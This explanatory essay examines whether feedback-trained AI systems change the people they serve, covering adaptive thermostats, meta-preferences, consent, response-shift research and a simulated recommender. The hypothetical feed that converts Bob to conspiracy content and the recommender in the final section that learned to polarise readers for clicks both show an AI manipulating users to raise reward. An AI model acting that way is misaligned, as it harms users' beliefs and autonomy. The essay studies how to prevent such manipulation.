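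A building must have some temperature, and the office model shows how much the choice of baseline matters. Suppose that without the new controller the office would have stayed at a temperature u₀. The occupants' comfort temperature would have settled at c₀ + s(u₀ − c₀), and a controller scored by that figure settles g/2 above it. With c₀ at 25 °C and g at 1, it chooses these settings:

| What would have happened without the controller | Setting, s = 0.5 | Setting, s = 0.9 |
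|---|---|---|
| Air conditioning fixed at 22 °C | 24.0 °C | 22.8 °C |
| Air conditioning fixed at 25 °C | 25.5 °C | 25.5 °C |
| No cooling, with the office at 30 °C | 28.0 °C | 30.0 °C |

The choice of baseline changes the answer by four degrees when people adapt halfway and by more than seven when they adapt almost fully. The baseline therefore matters most for the people a controller could change most. The first row also carries past overcooling into the new target, although the new controller didn't cause it.

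*Constructive Alignment* leaves the reference policy open, saying that the right one depends on people's culture and stage of development. A more practical approach is to compare one design with another. *What Human-AI Interaction Leaves Behind* (2026) analyses an experiment by Cabitza and Vicente in which 221 people worked on diagnostic cases with one of three kinds of AI help (advice, advice with a confidence rating, or feedback after each case). When they then worked on 30 cases alone, their accuracy differed by the kind of help they had received. The experiment measured skill, which is easier to score than taste, and it doesn't show how any group would have done without AI. But a company choosing between two feeds could run the same kind of trial on its users' tastes without having to define a feed that does nothing.

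### Influence that people would want

The inaction baseline may also be a poor target. Someone left alone might become lonelier or more extreme, and natural-shifts reward would then score the system by that person's changed judgements. Carroll and colleagues note that using either natural-shifts reward or the constraint means forgoing the chance to help people develop better than they would have alone.

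How much this view rules out depends on where the designer draws the line between the person and the world. A tutoring program may freely improve a student's knowledge of algebra if that knowledge counts as part of the world. But people who understand algebra judge lessons differently, so the designer might instead count the knowledge as part of the student's evaluative state, and the constraint would then forbid the program from teaching it.

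Farquhar and colleagues had to decide which traits of readers the system in their news simulation should have no incentive to change. They treated readers' interests as delicate and protected them, but let the system influence readers' loyalty to the service, on the assumption that a service may earn loyalty by being good. Someone worried about compulsive use would want loyalty protected too. The mathematics works with either choice. In the simulation, the method limited drift only in readers' interests, while loyalty changed about as fast as before.

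If a designer puts some parts of a person off limits to the system, a student's dislike of algebra will almost always be among them. But a student may hire a tutor in order to dislike algebra less, and to permit this, the designer would have to make an exception for changes that the student approves of.

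## The view that changes should be judged by whether people endorse them

Some philosophers, economists and computer scientists would make the exception for changes like the algebra student's the general rule. They think a system may change people as long as the change passes a test, which usually includes the person's own endorsement. They disagree about when the person has to endorse the change and which version of the person has to do so.

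Suppose a manager warms an office from 24 to 27 °C over several weeks, and the staff come to like it. Now suppose a system leads Bob into conspiracy content, and he comes to value it. Many people would accept the first change under some conditions and object to the second. A useful test would explain why without assuming that conspiracy theories are bad.

### Wanting to want something

People have preferences about their own preferences, known as meta-preferences. For example, someone can dislike exercise and wish they liked it. The economist David George used this idea to judge changes in taste. In *Moving from the Empirically Testable to the Merely Plausible*, George (2014) recalls sometimes feeling better off with fewer choices, which standard economics had trouble explaining. *Coping Rationally with Unpreferred Preferences* (George, 1998) had argued that having fewer options can leave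 people better off if it rids them of a preference they don't want. Someone who wants to stop craving biscuits, for instance, may lose the craving by keeping none at home.

Economists often modelled such conflicts as a struggle between a far-sighted self and a short-sighted one. George objects that this model can't tell us whether the whole person is better off, because one self gains what the other loses. Comparing natural Bob with influenced Bob raises the same problem. But if Bob is a single person who would rather not want conspiracy content, a system that gives him a taste for it makes him worse off by his own standard.

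The book *Preference Pollution* (George, 2001) argues that markets ignore people's desires about their desires. *Unpreferred Preferences* (George, 2001) gives one reason: the law recognises no property rights in a person's preferences, so a firm that gives its customers a taste they would rather not have doesn't have to compensate them.

Ashton and Franklin (2022), in *Solutions to preference manipulation in recommender systems require knowledge of meta-preferences*, apply the idea to recommenders. They criticise methods that remove or penalise a system's influence, because users welcome some of the changes it causes. One of the two researchers, for example, dislikes mushrooms but would like to enjoy them. People can also care about how a change happens. A listener might be happy to acquire a taste by exploring but resent acquiring it from advertisements.

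In the office, some staff may want to need less cooling because they care about energy use, and for them the warming passes the test. Many others have probably never considered what temperature they want to prefer, so the test gives no answer for them. Natural Bob doesn't want to become a conspiracy theorist, so the test rules out the change if he is asked beforehand. But Influenced Bob is probably proud of seeing through the official story, so if asked afterwards, he would approve of his new taste as well as the content.

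According to Carroll and colleagues, George's answer is that most changes affect only ordinary preferences. Even if meta-preferences change too, people can still judge the change as long as the two don't change together. This works for the office, since getting used to 27 °C is unlikely to alter what someone thinks about energy. It fails for Bob, because the beliefs that make him want the content also make him approve of wanting it. Ashton and Franklin expect meta-preferences to be more stable than ordinary ones. A nearby fast-food restaurant may change what people want for lunch but not their wish to be healthy, though they accept that a major event such as a chronic illness can change that wish too.

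### How the change came about

Nora Ammann, who works on AI alignment, would judge a change in someone's values by the process that produced it, instead of by the result. Suppose Daniel and Elsa both come to love jazz. Daniel suspects he is missing something, so he goes to concerts for weeks and gradually learns to enjoy them. Elsa joins a cult that reveres jazz and uses drugs and psychological pressure to make its members love it. They end up with the same taste, so the problem with Elsa's change can't be the taste itself. For Ammann, the difference is how far each of them directed the process and could have stopped it or changed its course. She calls a change legitimate if it came about in an acceptable way. *Value Malleability and its implication for AI alignment* argues that AI systems should neither cause illegitimate changes nor prevent legitimate ones.

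The change in the office passes this test if the manager announces the plan and the staff can halt it. It fails if the manager secretly raises the temperature a little every night, even though the final temperature is the same. This complicates the advice to move in small steps, because small steps spare people the discomfort that would have prompted them to object.

Bob's case depends on details that aren't in the reward table. If he went looking for conspiracy theories, read their critics and could have stopped at any time, the change may be legitimate even if his new beliefs are false. Ammann also describes Finley, who becomes obsessed with jazz because a recommender keeps showing videos about it. Nobody forced Finley, but Finley never set out to learn about jazz, and Ammann finds the case neither clearly legitimate nor clearly illegitimate. Recommenders probably change many people's tastes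 in this way, so the test often fails to give designers a clear answer in the cases where they most need one.

A designer needs a theory of manipulation to settle such cases. Franklin, Ashton and colleagues (2022), in *Recognising the importance of preference change*, distinguish manipulation from permissible preference change, but writers disagree about where the line falls. Ashton and Franklin describe manipulation as an outsider deliberately changing someone's preferences without permission, while others add that it must be hidden. A manager who announces the warming and ignores every objection is manipulating the staff by Ashton and Franklin's definition, but not by one that requires concealment.

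The word "deliberately" is also a problem. If the definition required intention, the office controller that re-measures comfort every week would not need people's permission, however much it changed what they find comfortable. Without that requirement, almost any product that happens to change its users' tastes would need their permission.

### Weighing one self against another

In *Choosing for Changing Selves* (2019), the philosopher Richard Pettigrew considers people who face choices that will change their values, such as whether to have a child. Someone who is content without children may expect to be glad of them as a parent. Pettigrew, in *Choosing for Changing Selves I*, recommends that the person decide as a collective made up of past, present and future selves. The value of an option a is then a weighted average of what it is worth to each self:

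V(a) = w₁U₁(a) + w₂U₂(a) + … + wₙUₙ(a), where the weights add up to 1

A University of Bristol description of the project compares this to combining many climate scientists' sea-level forecasts into one. It leaves open how to set the weights, which is the main question Pettigrew addresses in the book.

In Bob's example, the better policy depends on how the two versions of him are weighted. Let w be the weight on natural Bob and 1 − w the weight on influenced Bob. Over ten steps, always showing the content is worth −1,000w + 1,000(1 − w), and never showing it is worth 100w − 1,000(1 − w). The first total is larger whenever w is below 20/31, or about 65%, so with equal weights the system should convert him.

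The office model gives similar thresholds. Suppose c₀ is 25 °C and people adapt halfway (s = 0.5). Warming the office from 24 to 27 °C would then eventually move the staff's comfort temperature from 24.5 to 26 °C. The original staff would be much less comfortable at 27 °C than at 24 °C, while the adapted staff would be less comfortable at 24 °C than at 27 °C.

| Case | The change wins if the original self's weight is below |
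|---|---|
| Bob and conspiracy content, ten steps | 65% |
| Diana and exercise, ten steps | 65% |
| Warmer office, counting comfort only | 33% |
| Warmer office, counting energy savings too (g = 1) | 67% |

To protect Bob and still nudge Diana, someone would have to give natural Bob a weight above 65% and tired Diana a weight below it. Choosing those weights would require the moral judgement that the test was supposed to provide. A rule that looks neutral can be easy to exploit. If each self were weighted by how long it lasted, a system that converted Bob at the first of ten steps would leave natural Bob with a weight of 10%, and the average would favour the conversion.

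Carroll and colleagues also point out that people's plans can become inconsistent if they reset the weights at every decision. They find it unclear how to separate the weights from the scores, since natural Bob's −100 may already reflect the possibility that he could become a happy conspiracy theorist. The average, like the running total, works only if all the selves score on a common scale.

### A single privileged judge

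A designer could instead pick one reward function, R_θ*, and use it to score everything:

U = Σ R_θ*(sₜ, aₜ, sₜ₊₁), summed from t = 0 to t = H − 1

Carroll and colleagues call this privileged reward. A designer who picks natural Bob and energised Diana gets the answers most people want, but has to know those answers before choosing. A less arbitrary judge might be the person as they would be after full reflection. In the office, such a judge would know how quickly people adapt and how much energy the warming saves.

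Nobody can consult this judge, and there may be more than one. Natural Bob and influenced Bob could each reflect for years and still disagree if they started out trusting different sources. Even the right judge could approve a plan that made the actual person miserable, as Derek's original self does with poetry.

Developers may also create a privileged judge by accident, when a reward model blends the judgements of many people in many moods. Training a system on that blend treats it as the correct standard, although it may not match any actual person's view.

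### A veto for every self

Another approach is to require the different selves to agree. The philosopher L. A. Paul and the legal scholar Cass Sunstein proposed that a nudge is legitimate if the person is better off afterwards in their own judgement. Pettigrew objected that a manipulative nudge can create the judgement that excuses it, and suggested that people should approve both before and after. Carroll and colleagues extend this condition to systems that act over many steps. Under their rule of unambiguous desirability, a policy π is acceptable only if

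EU_θ(π) ≥ EU_θ(π_noop) for every reachable θ

Here EU_θ(π) is the expected total reward when the person in state θ judges every step, and π_noop is the policy of doing nothing. Every self that the system could bring about can veto a policy. Each self compares only its own totals for that policy and for doing nothing, so the rule doesn't need a common scale for different selves' rewards.

Doing nothing always passes, so the system needs a rule for choosing a better policy when one is available. It picks a Pareto-efficient policy, meaning that no other acceptable policy is at least as good for every self and better for at least one. Carroll and colleagues call the combined objective ParetoUD.

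The rule does permit some influence. In one of the paper's examples, Taylor can't decide between becoming a cook and becoming a teacher. Taylor would end up preferring whichever career they took, but every version of Taylor thinks that staying stuck is worst. The system may therefore encourage either career. The rule doesn't determine which, so an arbitrary tie-break could decide Taylor's career.

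With Bob, the rule permits only inaction. Suppose the system shows him conspiracy content in n of ten steps. Natural Bob values the result at 10(10 − n) − 100n = 100 − 110n. Doing nothing is worth 100 to him, so he vetoes any n above zero. Influenced Bob values the result at 200n − 1,000 and would accept any amount, but his approval can't override the veto. Randomising doesn't help, because the same calculation applies to the average number of showings. Even if Bob starts out as a conspiracy theorist, natural Bob is still reachable and keeps his veto, so the rule avoids locking Bob in. It also forbids the system from nudging Diana, whose numbers are the same.

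This result depends heavily on the baseline. Influenced Bob cannot veto inaction because it is the baseline, even though it is the worst possible outcome for him, at −1,000. Suppose instead that Bob's existing feed shows conspiracy content at every step, and the designer of a new system uses that feed as the baseline. Influenced Bob would then veto any reduction, so the new system would have to keep showing the content at every step.

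In the office, staff with a comfort temperature of 24.5 °C would accept any setting up to 25 °C, which is as close to their ideal as 24 °C is. They would veto 27 °C unless they valued the energy savings enough to make up for the discomfort, which in the model requires g to be at least 2. But the rule also gives a veto to people whom the controller could produce by cooling the office. Holding it at 20 °C could create staff with a comfort temperature of 22.5 °C, who on comfort alone would veto any setting above 24 °C. Staff used to warmer rooms would veto any setting below 24 °C, so the thermostat would have to stay there because of objections from people who might never exist. A designer could limit the veto to the staff as they are before and after the change, but on comfort alone the original staff would still reject 27 °C.

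The rule can also be too permissive. Carroll and colleagues describe a man who aims to drink two units of water a day but drinks one, and who always falls one unit short of his target. A system could make him so worried about dehydration that he aims for three units and drinks two. The rule allows this because every version of him thinks two units are better than one. But his own daily score falls from −1 to −5. He still misses his target by one unit, so the fall comes entirely from anxiety. Anxiety doesn't affect how he ranks the two amounts, because the calm man feels none and the anxious man's counts equally against both. Carroll and colleagues admit that the example is implausible, but it shows that every version of a person can endorse a change that harms them.

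### Consent before the change

Ashton and Franklin suggest asking people before changing them, since a system can produce approval afterwards. A recommender that understood how an item would change a user could describe the effect and ask permission. They compare this to film classification, which warns people about a film's content before they watch it. They concede that a system could first change someone's meta-preferences and then get sincere consent to the other changes.

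Asking repeatedly makes this easier. In the office model with s = 0.9, the controller that re-measures every week could ask the staff each Monday to accept a setting half a degree above their current comfort temperature. They might agree every time and end up at 30 °C, which they would have refused at the start. The system therefore has to ask for consent to the whole course of the change, before it has had much influence on the people it asks.

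Requiring people to approve of a change both before and after it happens handles two cases that other objectives get wrong. Derek's later dislike of the poet's life would stop his assistant, and Alice's original request would stop hers.

L. A. Paul's work on transformative experience raises a deeper problem. Having a child, for example, can teach people something they couldn't have learned otherwise and also change what they care about. Before the change, they don't know what the new life would be like for them, so their consent can't be fully informed. Pettigrew replies that they can treat this as ordinary uncertainty and estimate the value of the new life from other people's reports. Paul answers that someone who decides this way isn't choosing authentically. An AI system would face a further difficulty, because the reports come from people who have already changed. If Bob's future were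 judged by the reports of contented conspiracy theorists, for example, it would look good.

The philosopher Agnes Callard offers a partial solution. Callard argues that people can reasonably pursue something whose value they only dimly grasp, as Daniel does with jazz. On this view, they approve beforehand of an attempt that they can abandon.

This suits the office well. The staff can work at 27 °C and then vote on whether to go back, as long as the trial gives them enough time to adapt. A trial would help less with Bob. A system could convert him and then let him recover, but natural Bob would reject what influenced Bob had approved of, and someone would still have to choose whose judgment to follow.

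### Asking in practice

An assistant that applied these tests would need to find out what its users want to want. *A Representation of Preference over Preferences and the Act of Choosing* (Ji, 2025) sets out axioms under which a person's preferences reveal this. For example, a user wants to prefer news to conspiracy videos if they value willingly giving up the videos for the news more than the reverse. Ji proves that the axioms identify the person's ideal ranking of outcomes and a rule for which option they compare each choice with. An assistant could use this idea by letting people decide which options it will offer them later. Someone who asks it to hide videos they would otherwise click on may wish they didn't want to watch them, which their clicks wouldn't show. But they might only want to save time, so the assistant would still have to ask why.

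Consent could also be combined with the limit on influence that *Constructive Alignment* proposed in 2026. A user would approve the direction of a change, and the limit would control how far and how fast the system could take it. Office workers might agree to get used to warmer rooms, but by no more than three degrees in a summer. The limit would matter most for people who agree to each small step without foreseeing the overall result.

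Ashton and Franklin also suggest that a recommender show users the preferences it has inferred. For example, it could prompt someone who has watched several musicals from the 1970s to say whether they really enjoy them. If they say no, the system can treat the viewing as an anomaly instead of a new taste. This lets users correct a mistake before the system acts on it, but only if they can tell a new taste from a new habit of clicking.

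## Whether people changed or only their answers did

Office staff can try a warmer room and then vote on whether to keep it, but the result is only useful if their votes still mean what they used to. Suppose people who once called 27 °C "slightly warm" now call it "neutral". They may feel cooler than before at that temperature, or they may feel just as warm but mind it less. They may also feel and mind it as before, but now use "neutral" for whatever is normal in that building. A controller scored on votes earns the same reward in all three cases.

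### Response shift

Health researchers have worked on this problem for decades, because they judge treatments partly by asking patients how they are. The term "response shift" comes from a 1979 study in which Howard and colleagues examined a training course meant to make people less dogmatic. Vanier, Oort and colleagues (2021) explain in *Response shift in patient-reported outcomes* that participants rated themselves as more dogmatic after the course, yet said in interviews that it had helped. Howard and colleagues suspected that participants were now judging themselves by a different standard.

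Sprangers and Schwartz (1999), in *Integrating response shift into health-related quality of life research*, applied the idea to patients adjusting to serious illness. They define response shift as a change in what a person's self-rating means, and it can come about in three ways:

- **Recalibration** is a change in the scale. After a bout of worse pain, a patient may think that an earlier 8 out of 10 should have been a 6.
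- **Reprioritisation** is a change in how much each part of life counts. Someone who can no longer work may come to care more about friends.
- **Reconceptualisation** is a change in what the question is about. "Good health" might mean running ten kilometres before an illness and a day without pain after it.

Suppose a hidden gauge could measure how well a man's life is going, from 0 to 100. He rates his life out of 10 by comparing it with the best life he considers realistic. Before an illness, the gauge reads 70 and that best life would score 100, so he answers 7. The illness lowers the reading by a fifth, to 56, but it also lowers the score of the best life he considers realistic to 80. He still answers 7, because 56 is 70% of 80.

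Changed priorities can also produce two sevens. Suppose he rates his life by averaging his health, which he scores at 6, and his family life, which he scores at 8. The illness lowers his health to 4, and he now gives family life three-quarters of the weight, so the average is still 7. His life has gone from 7 to 6 by his old priorities and from 7.5 to 7 by his new ones. The illness made his life worse by either set of priorities, though his ratings show no change.

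Recalibration is a measurement problem, and a better questionnaire could in principle reveal the fall. But if the man's priorities have changed, he correctly reports what he now thinks of his life when he answers 7 the second time. Whether his life now deserves a 6 or a 7 depends on whether his old or new priorities count, as in the dispute between natural Bob and influenced Bob.

The parts are hard to separate in practice. *Response shifting*, a 2026 synthesis of 14 interview-based studies, found that changes of priority and of concept often occurred together. Patients also described comparing themselves with people in poorer health, which could lower their standards. All 14 studies inferred a response shift, though ten also noted other possible explanations.

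### Rating the past again

Howard and colleagues proposed a check now known as the then-test. People rate their present state and then, from memory, rate their earlier state again. Researchers treat the gap between this remembered rating and the one they gave at the time as recalibration. The man in the example would now rate his old life at 70/80, or about 8.8 out of 10, which is higher than his present 7 and so reveals the fall.

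*Patient-Reported Outcomes Measurement in Radiation Oncology* gives the example of a patient who rates his pain at 8 before radiotherapy and 5 afterwards. He still has discomfort, and when he sees the two scores together he decides that the first should have been 6, which reduces his improvement from three points to one.

The then-test depends on memory. If the man with the illness remembers his old life as a 60 on the gauge, he will rate it at 7.5, and most of the fall disappears again. Sébille, Lix and colleagues (2021), in *Critical examination of current response shift methods*, describe other ways the test can mislead. People may want their treatment to have been worth the effort, or may give the answer they think is expected. They may also reason that they must have been worse before, since treatment usually works.

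Marmura, Getgood and Bryant (2026), in *Does Recalibration Response Shift Alter Perceived Treatment Effects in Patient-Reported Outcomes*, recruited 171 patients with an average age of 24 who were having a knee ligament rebuilt. Before surgery, the patients scored their symptoms at 64 on average, on a scale where 100 is best. A year later, they scored their current symptoms at 79 and rated their pre-surgery symptoms from memory at 49. The average improvement was therefore 15 points using the original scores and 30 using the remembered ones.

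About three-quarters of the patients shifted by at least ten points on at least one measure. On the sports measure, 32% remembered their knees as more than ten points worse than they had originally reported, and 27% as more than ten points better. These shifts largely cancelled out, so the average shift was only three points. A building manager who looked only at average votes could likewise miss large changes in opposite directions.

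Marmura and colleagues accept that their figures probably mix changed standards with faulty memory. In a related interview study, they showed patients their original scores, and the patients said their remembered scores differed because their frame of reference had changed, not because they had forgotten. But people can explain such a gap sensibly without knowing its cause. Remembered scores were lower at two years than at one year on all six measures, which could mean that standards kept changing or that memories kept fading. Response shift theory predicts larger shifts in people who have had to cope with more, but neither coping style nor life events predicted the size of the shifts well.

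The same doubt applies to the southerners in China who judged their old homes harshly after moving north.

### Fictional patients and statistical models

Anchoring vignettes do not rely on memory. Researchers describe a fictional person in a fixed state of health and ask people to rate that state at two times. The description stays the same, so any change in its rating should come from the rater. In the gauge example, the man would rate a life at 40 as a 4 before his illness and a 5 after it.

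Vignettes work only if people rate the strangers in them as they rate themselves. Sébille and colleagues also warn that people may rate unfamiliar states on irrelevant grounds. Someone who has lived with an illness may rate the vignette higher than before because the illness proved more bearable than it sounds. That person has learned about the illness, but their scale may not have changed.

Researchers use statistical models to look for answers that change differently from the rest of a questionnaire. Suppose patients' ratings of their worst pain fall while their ratings of general pain stay the same. The patients may have got used to severe pain or, as Sébille and colleagues point out, they may have taken painkillers that work only on acute pain. The models assume that most questions have kept their meaning, because those questions are the standard for judging the others.

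That assumption looks doubtful in a study of 3,389 surgery patients in Alberta, Canada, published in *Abstracts Presented at the 32nd Annual Conference* of the International Society for Quality of Life Research. Patients answered a five-question health survey before surgery and again three and twelve months after it. Adjusting for recalibration increased the estimated benefit at three months from 1.58 to 1.97 on the model's scale. The knee patients' remembered scores also implied a larger benefit, so two quite different methods gave corrections in the same direction. But the Alberta model showed recalibration in four of the five questions, which left only the question about pain as a fixed basis for comparison.

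The chance of finding a response shift depends heavily on the method. *Response shift results of quantitative research using patient-reported outcome measures* (Sawatzky, Verdam and colleagues, 2024) combined 171 studies that tested for 5,597 possible shifts. On average, a test had a 20% chance of finding one. The chance was 14% for statistical models like the one used in Alberta, 30% for the then-test and 50% for regression methods. Some of the regression methods compare patients' ratings with ratings predicted from their medical condition. Patients' age, sex and illness explained little of the variation.

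An earlier review with the same main title, by Sawatzky, Sajobi and colleagues (2023), found that 87% of 150 studies had detected a response shift, but the studies ran 32 tests each on average. With 32 independent tests and a 5% false-positive rate, a study would have about an 80% chance of at least one positive result even if nothing had shifted. The better evidence is that 16% of all the individual tests were positive, about three times what chance alone would produce at that rate.

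In the 2024 analysis, the average shift was 0.30 standard deviations, and 0.45 when more than a year had passed. Many treatments change patients' ratings by a similar amount, so a response shift could hide a real benefit or mimic one. But more than four-fifths of these estimates came from the then-test. Sawatzky and colleagues had to ignore the direction of each shift because the studies differed too much. Random error therefore pushes the average up, and the average doesn't show whether people's standards usually rise or fall.

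### Life satisfaction after disability

People with disabilities usually rate their lives higher than outsiders do when imagining the same condition. In 1978, Brickman and colleagues found that paralysed accident victims were much happier than one would expect from their circumstances. Outsiders may underestimate how well people cope, or people with disabilities may use the rating scale differently.

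Comparing groups at a single time can't show whether people changed or only their answers did. *Quality of life and subjective well-being comparison* found that people in China with chronic spinal cord injuries were less satisfied with their lives than healthy people. The most common result among the injured people was "slightly dissatisfied", which the researchers took as a sign of adaptation. But nobody had recorded how satisfied these people were before their injuries, or soon after them. According to *Adaptation to disability*, an article on the health policy blog The Incidental Economist, most studies of such adaptation lack a measurement from before the disability began.

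Surveys that return to the same people for years can fill this gap. De Hond, Bakx and Versteegh (2019), in *Can time heal all wounds?*, used the Survey of Health, Ageing and Retirement in Europe (SHARE), which covers 17 European countries and Israel. They followed about 5,300 older people who developed lasting difficulty with everyday tasks such as shopping, cooking or managing money, having had none at first. Life satisfaction fell and then returned to its earlier level. SHARE's *Adapting to Functional Limitations* (2019) reports that this recovery took about five years. People's ratings of their own health did not recover.

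Stockel (2023), in *Adaptation in life satisfaction and self-assessed health to disability*, found a similar contrast among 9,543 people in Britain who developed a long-standing illness or disability. Their ratings of their life satisfaction and health both dropped sharply, but life satisfaction then recovered more.

This contrast counts against the simplest kind of recalibration. If people had become more generous with every scale, their health ratings should have recovered too. The contrast better fits a change of priorities, since someone in poor health can be satisfied with life by caring more about other things. The evidence isn't decisive, because de Hond and colleagues think people did adapt in how they rated their health, but too slowly to offset its decline. They also say their data can't separate a real improvement from a change in how people use the scale.

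The gap between the two ratings matters to anyone choosing a target, whatever its cause. A health service that allocated money by life satisfaction alone would conclude after five years that these people no longer needed help. Sen's objection to measuring welfare by contentment applies here, and the same people's answers to another question support it.

Researchers still disagree about how much people adapt to disability. De Hond and colleagues describe a 2007 study by Lucas that found no adaptation of life satisfaction in two large surveys. A year later, Oswald and Powdthavee analysed one of those surveys with a different statistical model and found considerable adaptation. In another study, Powdthavee found full adaptation to mild but not severe disability.

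Adaptation is also incomplete after other lasting losses. *Repeated Bereavement Takes Its Toll on Subjective Well-Being* cites a meta-analysis in which well-being stayed lower after the death of a spouse, divorce and unemployment, while the gains from marriage and childbirth faded. *Resilience, Life Events, and Well-Being During Midlife* reports that recovery from the death of a spouse takes about seven years and may never be complete. *Were COVID and the Great Recession well-being reducing?* quotes Diener and colleagues, who found that people adapted completely to marriage but had not fully adapted to unemployment or severe disability after many years.

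These lasting drops show that people don't always reset the scale to match their circumstances. If they did, ratings would return to normal after every kind of loss. An optimiser for life satisfaction would therefore have some incentive to prevent unemployment, but less to prevent losses that people get used to.

Even partial recovery may be overstated. *Scale Norming Undermines the Use of Life Satisfaction Scale Data* (2021) examines graphs of people's life satisfaction over ten years, with every year on the same scale. Among 1,127 people whose graphs moved by more than one point in total, only 147 ended close to where they began and also gave similar ratings on an ordinary scale. A stricter test found 75 such people out of 640. But the 1,127 and the 640 both include people whose lives had steadily improved and who had no loss to recover from, so these low proportions don't show that few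 people adapt to losses.

Questions about mood may be less open to recalibration than questions about life as a whole, because people can answer them by recalling how often they felt cheerful or low. The disability paradox is the belief that most older people stay happy despite declining abilities. Van Loon, Depla and colleagues (2023), in *The Disability Paradox?*, note that it may hold for some parts of well-being but not others, and they track positive mood, depressed mood and life satisfaction separately.

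### Identical rooms, different votes

Thermal researchers can put the same person through the same conditions twice, which disability researchers can't do. Shao, Chen and colleagues (2026), in *The effect of thermal expectation on occupants’ response to moderate temperature ramp*, did this with 30 people in a climate chamber. In both sessions, the temperature rose steadily from 25 to 29 °C over an hour. The researchers told participants before one session that the temperature would rise, and before the other that it would stay the same, in random order.

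When people expected a constant temperature, they reported feeling cooler and more satisfied, and they had less desire to cool down. Their average skin temperature and heart rate were the same in both sessions. PMV, which ignores expectations, would predict the same votes for both sessions.

The trial shows that information alone can change votes, but it doesn't show that only people's answers changed. People who aren't expecting heat may really feel less of it. Or people who are told that a room will get warmer may report warmth because they think they should. Skin temperature can't distinguish between these explanations, since it was the same either way. The usual relationship between sensation and satisfaction also held in both sessions. The information therefore seems to have changed how warm people felt, or said they felt, and their satisfaction changed to match.

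Shao and colleagues think that managing expectations could make people more willing to accept changing temperatures. A manager who seeks staff consent by announcing a warmer office may get worse votes than one who says nothing, so a controller rewarded for votes would do better if nobody knew about the warming. However, the sessions lasted only an hour, and the effect might fade once people could tell for themselves how the temperature was changing.

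Recent exposure can also change votes for a while. In *Effects of daytime cool vs warm exposure on evening thermal perception* (2022), Pallubinsky, Christoforou and colleagues had 31 people spend one working day in a room set to 21 °C and another in a room set to 28 °C, then go home, where it was about 23.5 °C on both days. An hour after leaving, people felt warmer if they had spent the day in the cool room, voting 1.4 on average, compared with 0.7 after the warm room. At the sensitivity that de Dear and Brager found in naturally ventilated buildings, warming the home by about 2.6 °C would change votes by the same amount.

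Five hours after people left the rooms, the difference was no longer statistically significant. The temperature they said they wanted at home didn't depend on which room they had been in. After both days, they voted on the warm side of neutral in the evening but on average still wanted to be slightly warmer, so a vote of "slightly warm" is not always a complaint.

The results are preliminary, and part of the effect may have been physical. Skin temperature tended to be higher after the cool day, perhaps because people had moved around more to warm up. But the study shows that a vote can shift for an evening without any sign that the person wants a different temperature. Researchers who surveyed people soon after they left a cold office could mistake this brief contrast for a lasting change in comfort.

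### Going back to the old condition

The most direct test of whether people have changed is to return them to the old condition, but their votes there may not be enough to tell. For example, staff who have spent a summer at 27 °C and now call it neutral will probably call 25 °C cool when they go back to it. They would do so whether they now felt cooler at 25 °C than they used to or had only started using "neutral" to mean the usual temperature.

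Letting the occupants control the thermostat would show whether they now prefer a warmer room. But people who had changed only their answers and people who had become more tolerant of warmth would both leave it at 25 °C. To tell these two groups apart, researchers could set the room to 27 °C and measure how much effort people make to cool it, such as walking to a control panel on another floor, then compare the results with those of newcomers.

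The timing of the test matters because of the carry-over that Pallubinsky and colleagues found. In the first hour, people might still be reacting to the contrast with the room they had just left, and after weeks at 25 °C they might have adapted back. Testing them the next morning and on several later days would show which part of the difference fades quickly. The researchers would also need to tell everyone the same thing about the temperature, because expectations alone could produce a difference.

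The results would support different views about what to optimise:

| What the measurements show | Likely explanation | View it favours |
|---|---|---|
| People vote for the new condition and choose it when they have control | Their feelings have changed | Let the target follow them, if the new condition is safe |
| Votes improve, but people still choose the old condition | They have recalibrated or become more tolerant | Use a standard that doesn't depend on their votes |
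| Satisfaction recovers, but health or abilities do not | Their priorities have probably changed | Set minimum standards for health, and ask whether people endorse the change |
| Votes depend on what people have heard about the condition | Their expectations have changed | Don't reward the system for changing expectations |

Retraining until the votes stop changing would be reasonable if the people themselves had changed, but if only their answers had, retraining could settle on a temperature that people had merely stopped complaining about.

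Nobody can reverse a permanent disability, so researchers have to combine weaker evidence. If remembered ratings, vignettes and mood measures agreed, recalibration would be easier to confirm or rule out, because each method fails for different reasons. Measuring what people can do would show whether their situation had improved, but not how much it mattered to them.

Bob would pass the choice test, since influenced Bob would pick the conspiracy content if he controlled his feed. His passing would show that more than his answers had changed, but natural Bob would still object to what he had become.

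## Whether systems trained on feedback do change people

Bob and the office that ends up at 30 °C are invented examples. They show what a system could gain by changing people, but not whether real systems do it. For a real system to treat its users as Bob's system treated him, its objective has to reward changing people, the system has to learn how to do so in training, and the method has to work on real people. Evidence for one of these conditions isn't evidence for the others. A system may never discover a change that would have increased its reward, and a strategy that works on simulated users may fail on real ones. A feed can also change its readers by accident, even if its objective doesn't reward doing so.

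### Simulated users

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2021) defines user tampering as a recommender's manipulation of people's opinions to increase their later engagement. The paper distinguishes between the incentive to tamper and learning to act on it. Tampering is learnable if the recommender could get more reward by affecting a user's opinions. A recommender exploits it if it makes recommendations that the same training would not have taught it to make if recommendations had no effect on opinions.

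Their simulated recommender offers a reader 30 political articles, each from a left-wing, centrist or right-wing source, and tries to get clicks. A strongly left-wing reader starts out clicking on 40% of left-wing articles and 10% of the others. Each article from the opposing side makes readers more likely to click on articles from their own side, up to a ceiling of 75%. Showing this reader only left-wing articles would bring 12 clicks if their tastes stayed the same. Suppose eight right-wing articles were enough to push the reader to the ceiling. Showing those first would bring 0.8 clicks, and the 22 left-wing articles after them would bring 16.5, for a total of about 17.

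The recommender learned to spend roughly the first quarter of the sequence finding out which side a reader was on, and the second quarter mostly showing articles from the other side. In the second half, it mostly showed articles from the reader's own side. It used the same strategy on partisan readers who were not in its training data, but not on centrists, because polarising them could not increase its reward.

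Tampering brought little extra reward. Kasirzadeh and Evans compared it with a rule that recommends at random for the first third of the sequence and then sticks with the source that has done best. The rule earned a similar total while showing readers far fewer polarising articles, yet repeated training runs kept converging on tampering. A company might therefore be able to give up tampering while losing almost no reward, but its training process wouldn't produce that result without intervention.

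Kasirzadeh and Evans wrote the polarising effect into their simulation. They based it on studies in which seeing many posts from the other side made people more partisan, and they simplified it heavily. Their result is good evidence that a standard learning algorithm will find a way to increase its reward by changing people, if one exists, but it can't show that such a way exists with real readers.

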